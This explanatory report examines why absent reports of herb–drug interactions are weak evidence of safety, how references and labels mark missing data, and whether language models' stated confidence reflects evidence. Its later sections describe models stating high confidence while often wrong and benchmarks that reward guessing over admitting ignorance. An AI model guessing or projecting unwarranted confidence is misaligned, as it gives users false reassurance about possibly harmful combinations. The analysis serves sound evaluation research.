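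**A report of an interaction may name the wrong ingredient, or none.** One respondent to a survey by Souza-Peres and colleagues blamed a "thyroid support formula", a name that doesn't identify the ingredients. "Ginseng" is a common name for several plants. Babos and colleagues found that 35 of the 107 published cases lacked an adequate description of the interacting products. Someone who searches a database for the herb's scientific name will miss reports like these.

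The losses at these five stages compound. If half the cases that reached each stage got through it, only about 3% of all cases would reach the database in a usable form.

Measured rates for ordinary medicines are close to that invented figure. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir in *Drug Safety* covered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by more intensive searching with those people had reported. The median share unreported was 94%. In 2001, the inspector general of the US health department cited an FDA-commissioned estimate that the agency heard of fewer than 1% of adverse events from supplements. That estimate is rough and predates the duty to report serious harms, which took effect in 2007. Neither figure is specific to interactions, which are probably harder to recognize because the reporter has to suspect two products at once.

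### What analysts can learn from the reports that arrive

Reports don't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many people took the product without trouble. Analysts therefore use disproportionality analysis to check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about all other products.

Souza-Peres and colleagues did this in a pilot study with two FDA databases. One, CAERS, held reports about foods and supplements. They searched its reports from January 2004 to June 2022 for St John's wort and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin activity in the nervous system.

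| | Serotonin syndrome | Other reactions only |
|---|---|---|
| Reports naming St John's wort | 5 (*A*) | 49 (*B*) |
| All other reports | 1,465 (*C*) | 68,597 (*D*) |

The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which divides the odds of the reaction in the first row by the odds in the second:

ROR = (*A*/*B*) / (*C*/*D*) = (*A* × *D*) / (*B* × *C*) = (5 × 68,597) / (49 × 1,465) ≈ 4.8

To see how much chance could have affected this, analysts calculate the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

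SE = √(1/*A* + 1/*B* + 1/*C* + 1/*D*) ≈ 0.47

The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 × e^(−1.96 × 0.47) to 4.8 × e^(1.96 × 0.47), or from 1.9 to 12.0. Souza-Peres and colleagues counted a result as a signal if it had at least one report and a lower limit above 1, so this one qualified.

A signal is a reason to investigate. It doesn't mean that people who take St John's wort are 4.8 times as likely to get serotonin syndrome. If 50 more users had reported an upset stomach, *B* would have been 99 and the ratio would have fallen to 2.4, even though nobody's risk of serotonin syndrome had changed. The result also depends on how broadly analysts define the reaction. More than 1,400 reports of serotonin syndrome is surprisingly many for a database of foods and supplements. The search included synonyms, so it may have picked up milder complaints.

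All eight pairs of supplement and reaction that the researchers could test in CAERS gave a signal, but the database doesn't record the other medicines a person was taking. Cranberry, for instance, had an odds ratio of 59 for bleeding. The database can't show whether cranberry causes bleeding when combined with warfarin or whether people on warfarin simply take a lot of cranberry.

FDA's database of drug reports, then called FAERS, records combinations of products. Souza-Peres and colleagues searched five years of its reports on the antidepressant escitalopram for serotonin syndrome in people who also took St John's wort. They found none, although the interaction is well known and four of the five references they consulted listed it. With no such reports, the odds ratio is zero and the formula for its standard error divides by zero, so the calculation can't give a margin of error. Anyone who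 treated the lack of reports as evidence of safety would have wrongly concluded that a dangerous combination was safe.

The same database showed a signal for bleeding with ginkgo and warfarin, but none with cranberry and warfarin, where three of only seven reports involved bleeding. Bleeding is so commonly reported with warfarin that a herb produces a signal only if its share of bleeding reports is well above that background. The ginkgo figure is also doubtful. The published table gives an odds ratio of 1,132, based on 771 bleeding reports for warfarin in total, but the cranberry row implies 7,888 such reports. With the cranberry row's background counts, the ginkgo ratio would be about 43, which is still a signal but a much smaller one.

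FDA is merging its databases. In March 2026 it launched the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System, which replaces FAERS, and it planned to move food and supplement reports into the new system in May. Searching in one place should be easier, but the merger can't add medicines that the original reports left out or reports that nobody filed.

### Why zero reports can mean almost anything

The number of reports to expect is the number of people who take the combination, multiplied by the risk of harm and by the share of harms that someone reports. Suppose that a combination seriously harms one user in 1,000 and that 1% of those harms reach the database. If the reports arrive independently, the chance of finding none is:

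| People taking both | People harmed | Expected reports | Chance of zero reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |

The risk is the same in every row. Zero reports would be good evidence against a risk this high if a million people took the combination, but almost no evidence if only 1,000 did.

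Suppose 1% of harms reach the database. If there are no reports from a million users, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the risk. With 10,000 users, the limit is 3 in 100.

For most herbs, nobody can say which row applies. Babos and colleagues note that people can get herbs without a prescription, which makes it hard to know how many use any one of them. Surveys are better at measuring total use. In one survey of more than 25,000 US adults, cited by Souza-Peres and colleagues, nearly 35% used botanical supplements, and nearly 70% of those also took prescription medicine. Combining herbs with medicines is therefore common, but these figures don't show how many people take one obscure herb with one particular drug. According to FDA, there are up to 100,000 supplement products.

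### What the published cases and studies cover

Doctors sometimes describe suspected interactions in medical journals, in far more detail than a database holds. Babos and colleagues searched the Medline database in October 2020 and followed up the references. They found 99 documents describing 107 cases, including five in which the patient died. The most common drug in these cases was warfarin, and the most common herb was St John's wort.

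The researchers then looked for clinical studies that could confirm or refute these reports, and found 65. The case reports involved 61 herbs and the studies covered 30, but only 14 herbs appeared in both. The search found no clinical studies of the other 47 herbs in the case reports.

Research has concentrated on a few plants. St John's wort had 17 studies and ginkgo had 11. Cranberry had one, although it was suspected of interacting with warfarin in eight cases, including two deaths. Popularity partly explains this, since 13 of the studied herbs were best sellers, but St John's wort was on neither of the two sales lists the researchers used.

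Where Babos and colleagues could make a comparison, about half of the clinical findings (52.7%) supported the reported reaction. Another 37.4% did not support it, and 16.5% showed the opposite, such as a lower drug level where the doctor had reported a higher one. The figures total more than 100%, so some findings must have been counted twice or one of the figures is wrong. Few studies had tested the same herb and drug together, so the researchers usually made an indirect comparison by checking whether the herb affected an enzyme or transporter that handles the drug.

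Case reports are often right about the direction of an effect, which makes them useful warnings. But many lack clinical support, and some are probably false alarms. In 15 cases the patient took the suspected product again, and in three the reaction didn't return. Journals also have little reason to publish a report of a patient who took two products and felt fine, so case reports can't show how common interactions are. Souza-Peres and colleagues write that very few single-herb products are associated with a clinically significant interaction. If so, most untested combinations are harmless, but that doesn't show which ones.

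Laboratory work can't easily fill the gap. Researchers can mix a herbal extract with liver enzymes in a dish, but Souza-Peres and colleagues explain that many plant chemicals dissolve poorly and barely get through the gut wall. The dish may therefore contain far more of them than a patient's blood would, and produce an interaction that doesn't occur in people. Experiments can also miss real interactions, because some can't show a herb prompting the body to make more of an enzyme, which is how St John's wort weakens many drugs. Animal studies often use injections, which bypass the gut, and animals' enzymes differ from ours.

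### One name, many products

Findings about one ginkgo extract may not apply to another, because two bottles labeled with the same herb may not match as closely as two tablets of the same approved drug, which contain nearly the same amount of the same chemical. The chemicals in a plant vary with the species, the part used, where it grew and when it was picked, and processing changes them again. In an example cited by Babos and colleagues, the body reportedly absorbs 45 times as much of the malaria drug artemisinin from the whole leaf of its source plant as from the pure compound.

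Contamination makes a case report harder to interpret, because someone who read only the names of the herb and the drug would blame the wrong substance. In one case, a patient who took turmeric during treatment with the cancer drug paclitaxel developed liver damage, but the turmeric product contained microcystin, a toxin made by algae-like bacteria. In another, a patient's diuretic stopped working while he was taking ginseng contaminated with germanium.

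Clinical studies can also leave it unclear what was in the product they tested. Souza-Peres and colleagues checked 16 recent clinical studies of herb–drug interactions and found that only half stated that anyone had analyzed or authenticated the product. This may be one reason why different teams often get conflicting results for the same herb. It also means that reassuring results for one product, such as the St John's wort extract Ze 117, don't cover other brands.

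### Kratom

Kratom, the leaf of the Southeast Asian tree *Mitragyna speciosa*, has opioid-like effects, and people take it for pain or to ease opioid withdrawal. Many of them probably also take other drugs that act on the brain.

Babos and colleagues collected only one published case for kratom, a death after the antipsychotic quetiapine rose to toxic levels. For cranberry, they collected eight cases and two deaths. FDA's drug database showed the opposite pattern, with 58 interaction reports and 42 deaths for kratom, and nine reports and no deaths for cranberry. Neither set of numbers measures risk. Doctors may be more inclined to publish a surprising case about a familiar fruit. A death involving kratom may be more likely to prompt a report because coroners test for drugs, and some of those who died may have taken several drugs.

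The quetiapine case raises the possibility that kratom slows the breakdown of the drug. A single death can't confirm this, since the patient's dose, other medicines or genes might also explain the high quetiapine level. Two of the six interaction references that Babos and colleagues consulted did warn about the combination, but because the effects of kratom and quetiapine could add up, which is a different mechanism.

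Their 2020 search found no clinical study of kratom with any medicine. Tanna and colleagues later gave kratom tea to 12 healthy volunteers and reported in 2023 that it slowed the breakdown of dextromethorphan, which depends on the enzyme CYP2D6. That is direct evidence of an interaction, and a reason for caution with other medicines that CYP2D6 breaks down. Quetiapine's breakdown depends mainly on CYP3A, so the finding doesn't explain the death. No one knows how often people take kratom with quetiapine or how many of them are harmed.

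## How do drug references and labels say that data are missing?

A few references have a separate rating for drug combinations that nobody has studied. Others use the same phrase whether or not researchers have tested a pair, and many herbal products come with no safety information at all.

### Rating scales with a place for "unknown"

NatMed Pro (formerly Natural Medicines) is a subscription database of more than 1,400 vitamins, herbs, other supplements and foods. Its *Safety and effectiveness rating* sets out the evidence required for each safety rating. "Likely safe" requires at least two randomized trials, a meta-analysis (which pools the results of several studies) or large-scale monitoring after sale, covering several hundred patients and consistently showing no significant serious harm. A product can also qualify by passing a review as rigorous as FDA's. "Possibly safe" requires less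 evidence, which the editors don't consider enough to recommend a product to most people. Three ratings, from "possibly unsafe" to "unsafe", require evidence of harm. The last, "insufficient evidence", means that there is too little reliable evidence to rate the product's safety.

"Likely safe" therefore comes close to evidence of safety, but only for harms above a certain frequency. If none of 300 patients had a serious harm, the risk could still be up to 1%, by the rule of three. The rating also applies only to the product taken alone, and the editors rate interactions separately.

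One product can have several safety ratings. Camphor is "likely safe" on the skin and "unsafe" by mouth. According to NatMed Pro, a supplement might be "likely safe" for a few weeks but have insufficient data on longer use. The company says that evidence is often missing or severely deficient and that its entries acknowledge this. But it also gives commercial brands a single overall score, and under its criteria either insufficient evidence about an ingredient or a poor safety rating can lower that score. Someone who sees only a low score can't tell whether it reflects a known safety problem or a lack of evidence.

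LiverTox is a US government website on liver injury from medicines and supplements. *Categorization of drugs implicated in causing liver injury* (Björnsson and Hoofnagle, 2016) sorted the site's drugs by the number of convincing published cases: at least 50 for category A, 12 to 49 for B, 4 to 11 for C, 1 to 3 for D, and none for E. On that count alone, a drug that millions of people have taken without trouble would be in category E along with one that hardly anyone has taken.

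LiverTox gives separate ratings to drugs with no convincing cases of liver injury despite extensive use (E, "unlikely") and drugs too new or too rarely used to judge (X, "unknown"). It uses E* for drugs that experts suspect but that have no convincing published case.

FDA's *Drug Induced Liver Injury Rank (DILIrank) Dataset*, which covers 1,036 approved drugs, has a middle group called "ambiguous" for drugs that reviewers could not confirm or rule out as the cause of liver injury. The evidence on these drugs was reviewed and found unclear, whereas LiverTox's X means there is too little evidence to judge.

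The University of Liverpool's interaction checker for HIV medicines has separate marks for no interaction and no data. Liverpool Drug Interactions Group's *Interaction Report* (2026) defines green as "no clinically significant interaction" and grey as "no clear data". Red, amber and yellow mark potential interactions, with yellow for weak ones. *How the Site Has Changed and the Best Way for Nurses* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the checker had about 47,000 monthly users. The World Health Organization's annex *Key drug interactions for ARVs* states that its list of important interactions is not exhaustive and refers readers to the Liverpool checker for a fuller one.

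A green rating doesn't always mean that someone has tested the two drugs together. Hodge's slides define it as "no interaction expected", and that expectation can come from pharmacology rather than a test. In 2009, the Liverpool Drug Interactions Group began to separate interactions supported by data from those it had predicted from how the body breaks down and removes each drug (*New format interaction charts*).

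In its chart for herbs and minerals, the Liverpool Drug Interactions Group (2026) expects no clinically relevant interactions with the HIV drugs abacavir, lamivudine and zidovudine. For one form of tenofovir, it advises caution with licorice and cubeb pepper, which could raise the drug's level, and calls the effect of green tea and turmeric "unclear".

These distinctions are easy to lose in a summary. Reports generated from the checker explain only the red, amber and yellow results and list the green and grey ones at the end. A chatbot that summarized only the explained results would leave out both the pairs with no expected interaction and those with no clear data.

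Lexicomp, a commercial reference, rates interactions from A to X. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* (Phan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes the lowest rating, A, as "no known interaction". That phrase applies both when a good study found no interaction between a pair and when nobody has studied the pair, so A is in the middle column of the table.

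| Reference | Shown safe | Not shown either way | Shown harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatMed Pro, for a supplement taken alone | Likely safe; possibly safe, on weaker evidence | Insufficient evidence | Possibly unsafe; likely unsafe; unsafe |
| LiverTox, for liver injury | E: unlikely | E*: unproven but suspected; X: unknown | D: possible; C: probable; B: highly likely; A: well known |
| Liverpool checker, for HIV medicines | Green: no interaction expected, from studies or prediction | Grey: no clear data | Yellow: potentially weak; amber: potential; red: do not combine |
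| Lexicomp, for interactions | No separate rating | A: no known interaction | B: no action needed; C: monitor; D: consider changing treatment; X: avoid |

The columns are approximate. "Shown harmful" includes Liverpool's predicted interactions and Lexicomp's B rating, which calls for no action. The same letter can also mean different things in different references. X means "unknown" in LiverTox and "avoid" in Lexicomp, while A is LiverTox's worst rating and Lexicomp's mildest. A model that repeated a letter without naming the scale could reverse its meaning.

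### What official labels state, and what they leave out

European rules for medicine labels require a company that has done no interaction studies to state this clearly. The standard sentence is "No interaction studies have been performed." Because this sentence describes the research, a reader is unlikely to mistake it for a reassuring result.

The European Medicines Agency's herbal monographs, which summarize what regulators accept about a plant, often have "None reported" under interactions. The phrase could describe a herb that did well in several trials or one that nobody has ever tested. For an untested herb, it is true but sounds much more reassuring than a statement that interactions haven't been studied. It is also weak evidence that a herb has no interactions, because many harms go unreported.

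In the United States, the FDA used to summarize a drug's risk in pregnancy with the letter A, B, C, D or X. A drug got a C if animal studies had shown harm to the fetus and there were no adequate human studies, or if there were no adequate studies in either animals or humans. A C could therefore mean either evidence of harm in animals or a lack of adequate data.

The letters also looked like grades, so people assumed that risk rose steadily from A to X, but the definitions of D and X depended on how a drug's risks compared with its benefits. Birth control pills were in category X largely because a pregnant woman has no use for them. In UT Southwestern's *Q&A* (2019), the obstetrician John Byrne explained that the letters made it hard to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks.

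FDA's Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule, issued in 2014 and in force from 2015, replaced the pregnancy letter categories with text. Each label must now include a summary of the known risks and the data behind them, and make clear when human data are missing. A doctor can then see whether a warning is based on human data, animal data or no data.

The new format shows where data are missing, but it can't supply them. *Breastfeeding Interruption and Resumption* (Petroaie, Carauleanu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 290 medicines approved between 2010 and 2019. Only 10.7% of the labels had human data on pregnancy, and 2.8% had such data on breastfeeding. Adoption was also slow. Of 138 products submitted before the rule took effect, 45 still lacked the new format at the June 2019 deadline.

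Regulators also describe the same drugs differently. *Topical review*, an article on multiple sclerosis drugs and breastfeeding, cites a comparison in which US and European labels differed on pregnancy for about 68% of drugs and on breastfeeding for 71%. A chatbot's answer could therefore depend on which label it retrieved.

Some herbal products carry no warning about known interactions. Raynor, Dickinson and colleagues (2011), in *Buyer beware?*, bought 68 products containing St John's wort, ginkgo, Asian ginseng, garlic or echinacea from shops in one British city. They compared the packages and leaflets with the main safety points in US government fact sheets. Of the 68 products, 51 (75%) included none of these points. None of the 12 ginkgo products included any, not even the increased risk of bleeding. Ten of the 15 St John's wort products mentioned no interactions, although the herb can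 weaken oral contraceptives and several other important medicines.

Raynor and colleagues did the study just before stricter European rules took full effect in April 2011, so it doesn't describe the products in British shops today. Two of the St John's wort products were already registered under those rules, and each covered 14 of the 16 points. Most of the other packages lacked warnings that were freely available elsewhere, so a missing warning was almost no evidence of safety.

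### Missing data in breastfeeding references

LactMed, a database from the US National Library of Medicine, covers medicines in breast milk and their effects on infants. Of the 1,408 medicines it listed in 2018, 54% had no data on safety in breastfeeding and only 2% had sound evidence, according to Petroaie and colleagues. The figures come from an April 2019 commentary by Byrne and Catherine Spong in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Is that medication safe when breastfeeding*, a news story reposted by OrthoAtlanta, dates the count to November 2018 and quotes Spong as saying that recommendations for the 2% were based on "strong data".

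A later count, from December 2020, gave similar results. Of 1,408 medicines, the same total as before, 51% had no data and 2% had strong data. A medicine's data counted as strong only if it had good studies in all four of LactMed's categories: drug levels in the mother, drug levels in the infant, effects on the infant, and effects on milk production. For drug levels in the mother alone, 30% of medicines had strong data.

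The gaps are also smaller for the most commonly used medicines. Among 103 medicines commonly used during breastfeeding, 10% had no data and 15% had strong data. The 54% figure therefore fairly describes the database but overstates how often a typical question has no answer.

The Greek study *Medication Intake as a Factor for Non-Initiation and Cessation of Breastfeeding* checked medicines that new mothers had taken against two references. LactMed had too little information to classify 17.5% of them, and Thomas Hale's handbook *Medications and Mothers' Milk* had too little for 13.2%. The researchers counted 63.1% of the medicines as compatible or probably compatible with breastfeeding under LactMed, but 54.3% under Hale.

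Such differences arise partly because references have different policies for missing data. *Medication Safety in Breastfeeding* (Spencer, Thomas and Trondsen Pawlowski, 2022) cites a review that found package inserts the most restrictive source and LactMed the least. For example, Spencer and colleagues note that researchers had not studied GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes, in breastfeeding. Without that data, the labels recommended against using them, while Spencer and colleagues reason that such large molecules probably enter milk only in small amounts and that the infant's gut is unlikely to absorb them.

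Too much caution also has drawbacks. Petroaie and colleagues report that 57 of the 847 women in the Greek study stopped breastfeeding because of a medicine, 39 of them on professional advice that the researchers considered mistaken. The numbers don't show how many of those mistakes came from treating missing data as a danger. That mistake would be under-closure whenever good evidence of safety was available.

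### How far databases disagree

Phan and colleagues interviewed 658 patients with chronic diseases at two hospitals in Vietnam and found that 320 were using herbal medicines. They then looked up the patients' herbs and medicines in four references: Lexicomp, Micromedex, Medscape and *Stockley's Herbal Medicines Interactions*. The references flagged 120 pairs in total, mostly a herb with a medicine but in a few cases two herbs. Of these pairs, 104 (87%) were flagged by only one reference and two (1.7%, although the abstract gives 0.7%) by all four.

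The counts are not quite consistent. Medscape flagged 51 pairs, Lexicomp 33, Micromedex 24 and Stockley's 12. These add up to 120, but there could be 120 different pairs only if the databases never overlapped, and some overlaps were reported. If the counts for each database and the reported overlaps are both right, there were only 97 different pairs, and 81 of them (84%) were each flagged by only one database. Either total supports the main finding that the databases flagged few of the same pairs.

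Phan and colleagues also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They got −0.065 and concluded that the four databases agreed less often than they would have by chance. That goes too far, because the calculation left out the pairs that none of the databases had flagged, on which they all agreed.

Leaving out the pairs that no database flags lowers kappa. Suppose four databases each flag a different quarter of the remaining pairs. Any two databases then agree on half of these pairs, which neither flags. Chance alone would produce 62.5% agreement (0.75² + 0.25²), so kappa would be negative even if the databases also agreed on thousands of the pairs left out.

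A more basic problem is that Phan and colleagues counted four different labels as "none" when comparing the databases: Lexicomp's "no known interaction", Micromedex's "unknown", Medscape's "no interactions found" and Stockley's "nothing expected". Stockley's label is a prediction, Medscape's describes the result of a search, and Micromedex's offers no reassurance. When one database flagged a pair and three didn't, the study can't show whether the three contradicted the warning or had no information. Some may not have listed the herb, since the researchers excluded only herbs missing from all four.

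Of the 320 herb users, 135 (42%) took at least one plant that none of the four databases covered. The most common of these were the leaves of vối (*Syzygium nervosum*) and pandan. Both plants are familiar in Vietnam, so the gap reflects what the databases cover more than how rare the plants are.

The missing plants also affect the study's main result, that 31% of herb users had a potential interaction. That figure is the 100 patients with a flagged pair divided by all 320 users. A patient who took only vối leaves would count as having no interaction, although nobody could check for one. If all 100 flagged patients were among the 185 whose plants the databases covered, the rate in that group would be 54%.

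Relying on one database risks missing interactions that others flag. Even Medscape, which flagged the most pairs, included only about half of those flagged by the four databases combined. The results don't show which database is right, because flagging more pairs could mean better coverage or more false alarms, and Phan and colleagues did not check whether any patient had been harmed.

Langley, Rillamas-Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Validation and Utility of Drug-Nutrient Interaction and Dietary Supplement Mechanistic Activity*, tested whether the evidence supports listed interactions. They searched NatMed and retrieved 315 potential interactions between supplements and the cancer drug doxorubicin, covering 115 ingredients and five ways the substances might affect each other. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed the evidence independently, discussed their disagreements, and rejected 20 of the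 315 (6.4%).

This is a good result for NatMed, but it covers only the interactions that the database lists. The researchers did not look for missed interactions, so the 6.4% doesn't show how strongly a missing entry suggests that there is no interaction. To find that out, they would need an independent list of real interactions and a count of how many NatMed includes. The pharmacists also found that the data came mostly from preclinical work and rarely showed how the effect depended on dose, so some listed interactions may never matter to a patient. Langley and colleagues recommend using more than one database.

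### What "no interactions found" means

When a checker displays "no interactions found", it has searched one database and found no warning about the combination of products the user entered. The editors may have reviewed good studies and found nothing to report, decided that a small effect wasn't worth listing, or had no study to review. The checker may also have failed to recognize a product, especially one entered by brand name.

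A "no known interaction" message is most reassuring for two widely used prescription drugs, because companies have usually tested how the body clears them and many patients have taken them. Interaction checkers use the same wording for an obscure herb, and they rarely state what they cover.

Checkers have a practical reason not to mark every gap. With 1,400 supplements and 1,400 medicines there are almost two million possible pairs, and researchers have studied very few of them. If a hospital's software interrupted the pharmacist for each unstudied pair, the pharmacist would soon ignore alerts, including the important ones. Liverpool's grey mark is easier to maintain because the checker covers only one group of medicines. A general checker could still display "no data", without an alert, when a user looks up an unstudied pair.

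A search that finds no interactions also applies only to the name the user entered, not to a particular bottle. NatMed Pro warns that results for one formulation don't apply to others.

A second database can help only if it covers the herb. All four databases in the Vietnamese study would have listed no interaction between vối leaves and the blood thinner clopidogrel, whether or not the leaves affect the drug.

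## Does a model's stated confidence show how much evidence exists?

Because drug references often don't mark the pairs that nobody has studied, a user may judge an answer by how sure the chatbot sounds. But "I'm fairly sure it's fine" can refer to any of three quantities:

- the chance that a particular statement is correct, such as "no interaction is listed"
- the chance that the combination does harm
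- the strength of the evidence, meaning how well anyone has checked

A chatbot can be perfectly calibrated about whether references list an interaction and still mislead people about whether one exists. Suppose it answers "no interaction is listed" for 1,000 pairs of common prescription drugs and for 1,000 pairs of an obscure herb and a medicine. It states 95% confidence every time, and 950 of its answers in each group are correct. The drugs are well studied, so the 50 pairs that references list are the only ones that interact. Among the herb pairs, 150 interact, but references list only 50 of them.

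| | Stated confidence that nothing is listed | Correct answers | Interactions among the 950 unlisted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | 95% | 950 of 1,000 | 0 |
| Obscure herbs | 95% | 950 of 1,000 | 100 (about 11%) |

The user sees the same 95% in both cases, although an unlisted herb pair has about one chance in nine of being harmful.

An estimated chance of harm doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A pharmacologist might estimate a 10% chance for an untested herb because one herb in ten interacts with that medicine. The estimate could also be about 10% for a herb that showed signs of an interaction in the laboratory but none in a good study afterward.

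The fact-checking system in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) partly separates confidence from evidence. It gives a verdict (confirmed, refuted or uncertain), a confidence score, and a tag for the type of source, ranked from direct testing down to the model's own memory. The memory tag would be a useful warning on an answer about a herb. But an academic paper gets the same tag whether it reports a test of the combination or only mentions it.

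### Measuring calibration

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in a bin and *n* is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared distance between each stated confidence, *c*, and the outcome, *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

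Brier score = (1 / *n*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

On both measures, 0 is the best possible score.

Suppose two models each make ten statements about interactions and get seven right. Model A states 90% confidence in five statements, all of which are right, and 40% confidence in the other five, two of which are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.4| = 0.05. Its Brier score is (5 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.125.

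Model B's stated confidence is always 70%, so a user can't tell from it which statements to doubt. Its ECE is a perfect 0, but its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21, which is worse than model A's.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) prove in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that a model can also be calibrated while ignoring how much evidence it has. They split the squared error in a model's confidence into two parts. The first is the error in its average confidence on each question. The second is the error in how its confidence changes when the evidence on that question changes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time when it has the key document and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and the two cases are equally common. If it states 50% confidence in both, its average is right and the first part is zero. But its confidence is off by 0.4 each time, so the second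 part is 0.4² = 0.16.

Both scores depend on which answers are counted as correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared two models' raw stated confidence with adjusted versions of it on 141 answers. The adjusted confidence did better when a correct answer had to match the reference text exactly, but worse when people judged the answers, mainly because using it led to many correct answers being rejected.

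If nobody has tested a herb and a medicine together, there is no known answer against which to check a model's claim that the combination is safe. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) excludes questions that have no definitive answer from its calibration scores, although it still counts how often models abstain on them. So a good calibration score reflects a model's performance on questions that someone has already answered, and provides little information about its performance on untested combinations.

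### Where the number comes from

Researchers get a confidence figure from a model in three main ways.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, ℓ, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the only choices are "interacts" and "doesn't interact", the probability of the second is e^ℓ₂ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂). With scores of 0 and 2, that is 88%. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues used such probabilities in two ways that are still common. For P(True), they asked a model whether its own answer was correct and read off the probability of "true". For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it knew the answer. They found that larger models were better calibrated.

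Researchers can check whether a model is guessing by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Disagreement like that is a good sign of guessing, but agreement is harder to interpret, because a model that has seen nothing about a herb may still answer "no known interactions" ten times out of ten.

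The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a percentage. Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning (further training on examples) could teach a model to state well-calibrated confidence. Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that models without such training tended to be overconfident.

Those early studies used models that are long out of date, but their methods have a limitation that still applies to newer models. Each method measures something about the model rather than how much evidence exists. If P(IK) is low for a question about a herb, the answer may be in a journal the model never learned from, or the answer may not exist.

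### Stated and internal confidence on medical questions

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was well calibrated, with average stated confidence of 81% and accuracy of 83%. The older GPT-4o stated 91% confidence on average but got 78% right, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, stated 99% but got half the questions wrong.

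The researchers then added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed. The researchers describe this as a failure to take in uncertainty, but the warnings removed no facts and accuracy hardly changed either, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

The models did worse in a second experiment, in which the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose it only 19% of the time, and no model chose it more than 38% of the time. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, which gave some warning even when it chose another option. The wording may have made the models look worse than they were, because the questions still contained enough information. Only the right option was missing, so a model that knew the answer had no true statement to choose.

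This experiment also compared stated confidence with token probabilities, except for GPT-5, whose developer doesn't provide them.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Average token probability | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 88% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 91% | 37% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97% | 28% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.8% | 66% | 24% |

*Results from Tahermazandarani and colleagues, with the correct option removed.*

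LLaMA's stated confidence was almost unrelated to its token probability, which was barely above the 25% expected from an even split across four options. For the two GPT-4o models, stated confidence matched token probability, but both were far too high. A model's stated confidence can therefore match its internal confidence and still mislead the user.

Results for newer models are mixed on whether stated confidence or token probability is more reliable. Li and colleagues asked four models, before each answered, whether it had enough information to be right. On real emergency-room cases, Kimi K2.6's stated confidence had a better (lower) Brier score than its token probability, 0.131 versus 0.219. On medical licensing questions, the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B showed the reverse, with 0.250 for stated confidence and 0.132 for token probability.

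Removing the right answer also has little effect on how often recent models abstain from questions outside medicine. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao et al., 2026) tested eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models on 194 questions from Arctic research, always with the option to abstain. When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest increases, about 11 points each, and the only statistically significant ones. The models differed mostly in how often they abstained overall. Every question had a published answer, so the experiment didn't test how the models would treat a question that science hasn't settled.

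### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests reward models for guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will score higher on average than one that knows just as much but admits when it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

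"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the paper predicts that the resulting model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts about an obscure herb may also appear only once, if they appear at all.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the test's instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects this many points from answering:

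*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The result is higher than the zero points given for "I don't know" only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2).

A confidence target would discourage wild guesses, but it wouldn't prevent false reassurance about herbs. Suppose again that 90% of untested herbs are harmless with a given medicine. A model that calls all of them harmless would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per answer, even though it has no evidence about any particular herb, while "I don't know" would score 0. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of retrieval systems, uses a stricter rule that deducts 4 points for an error, but the model would still average 0.5 points. It would score better by abstaining only if the target were above 90%.

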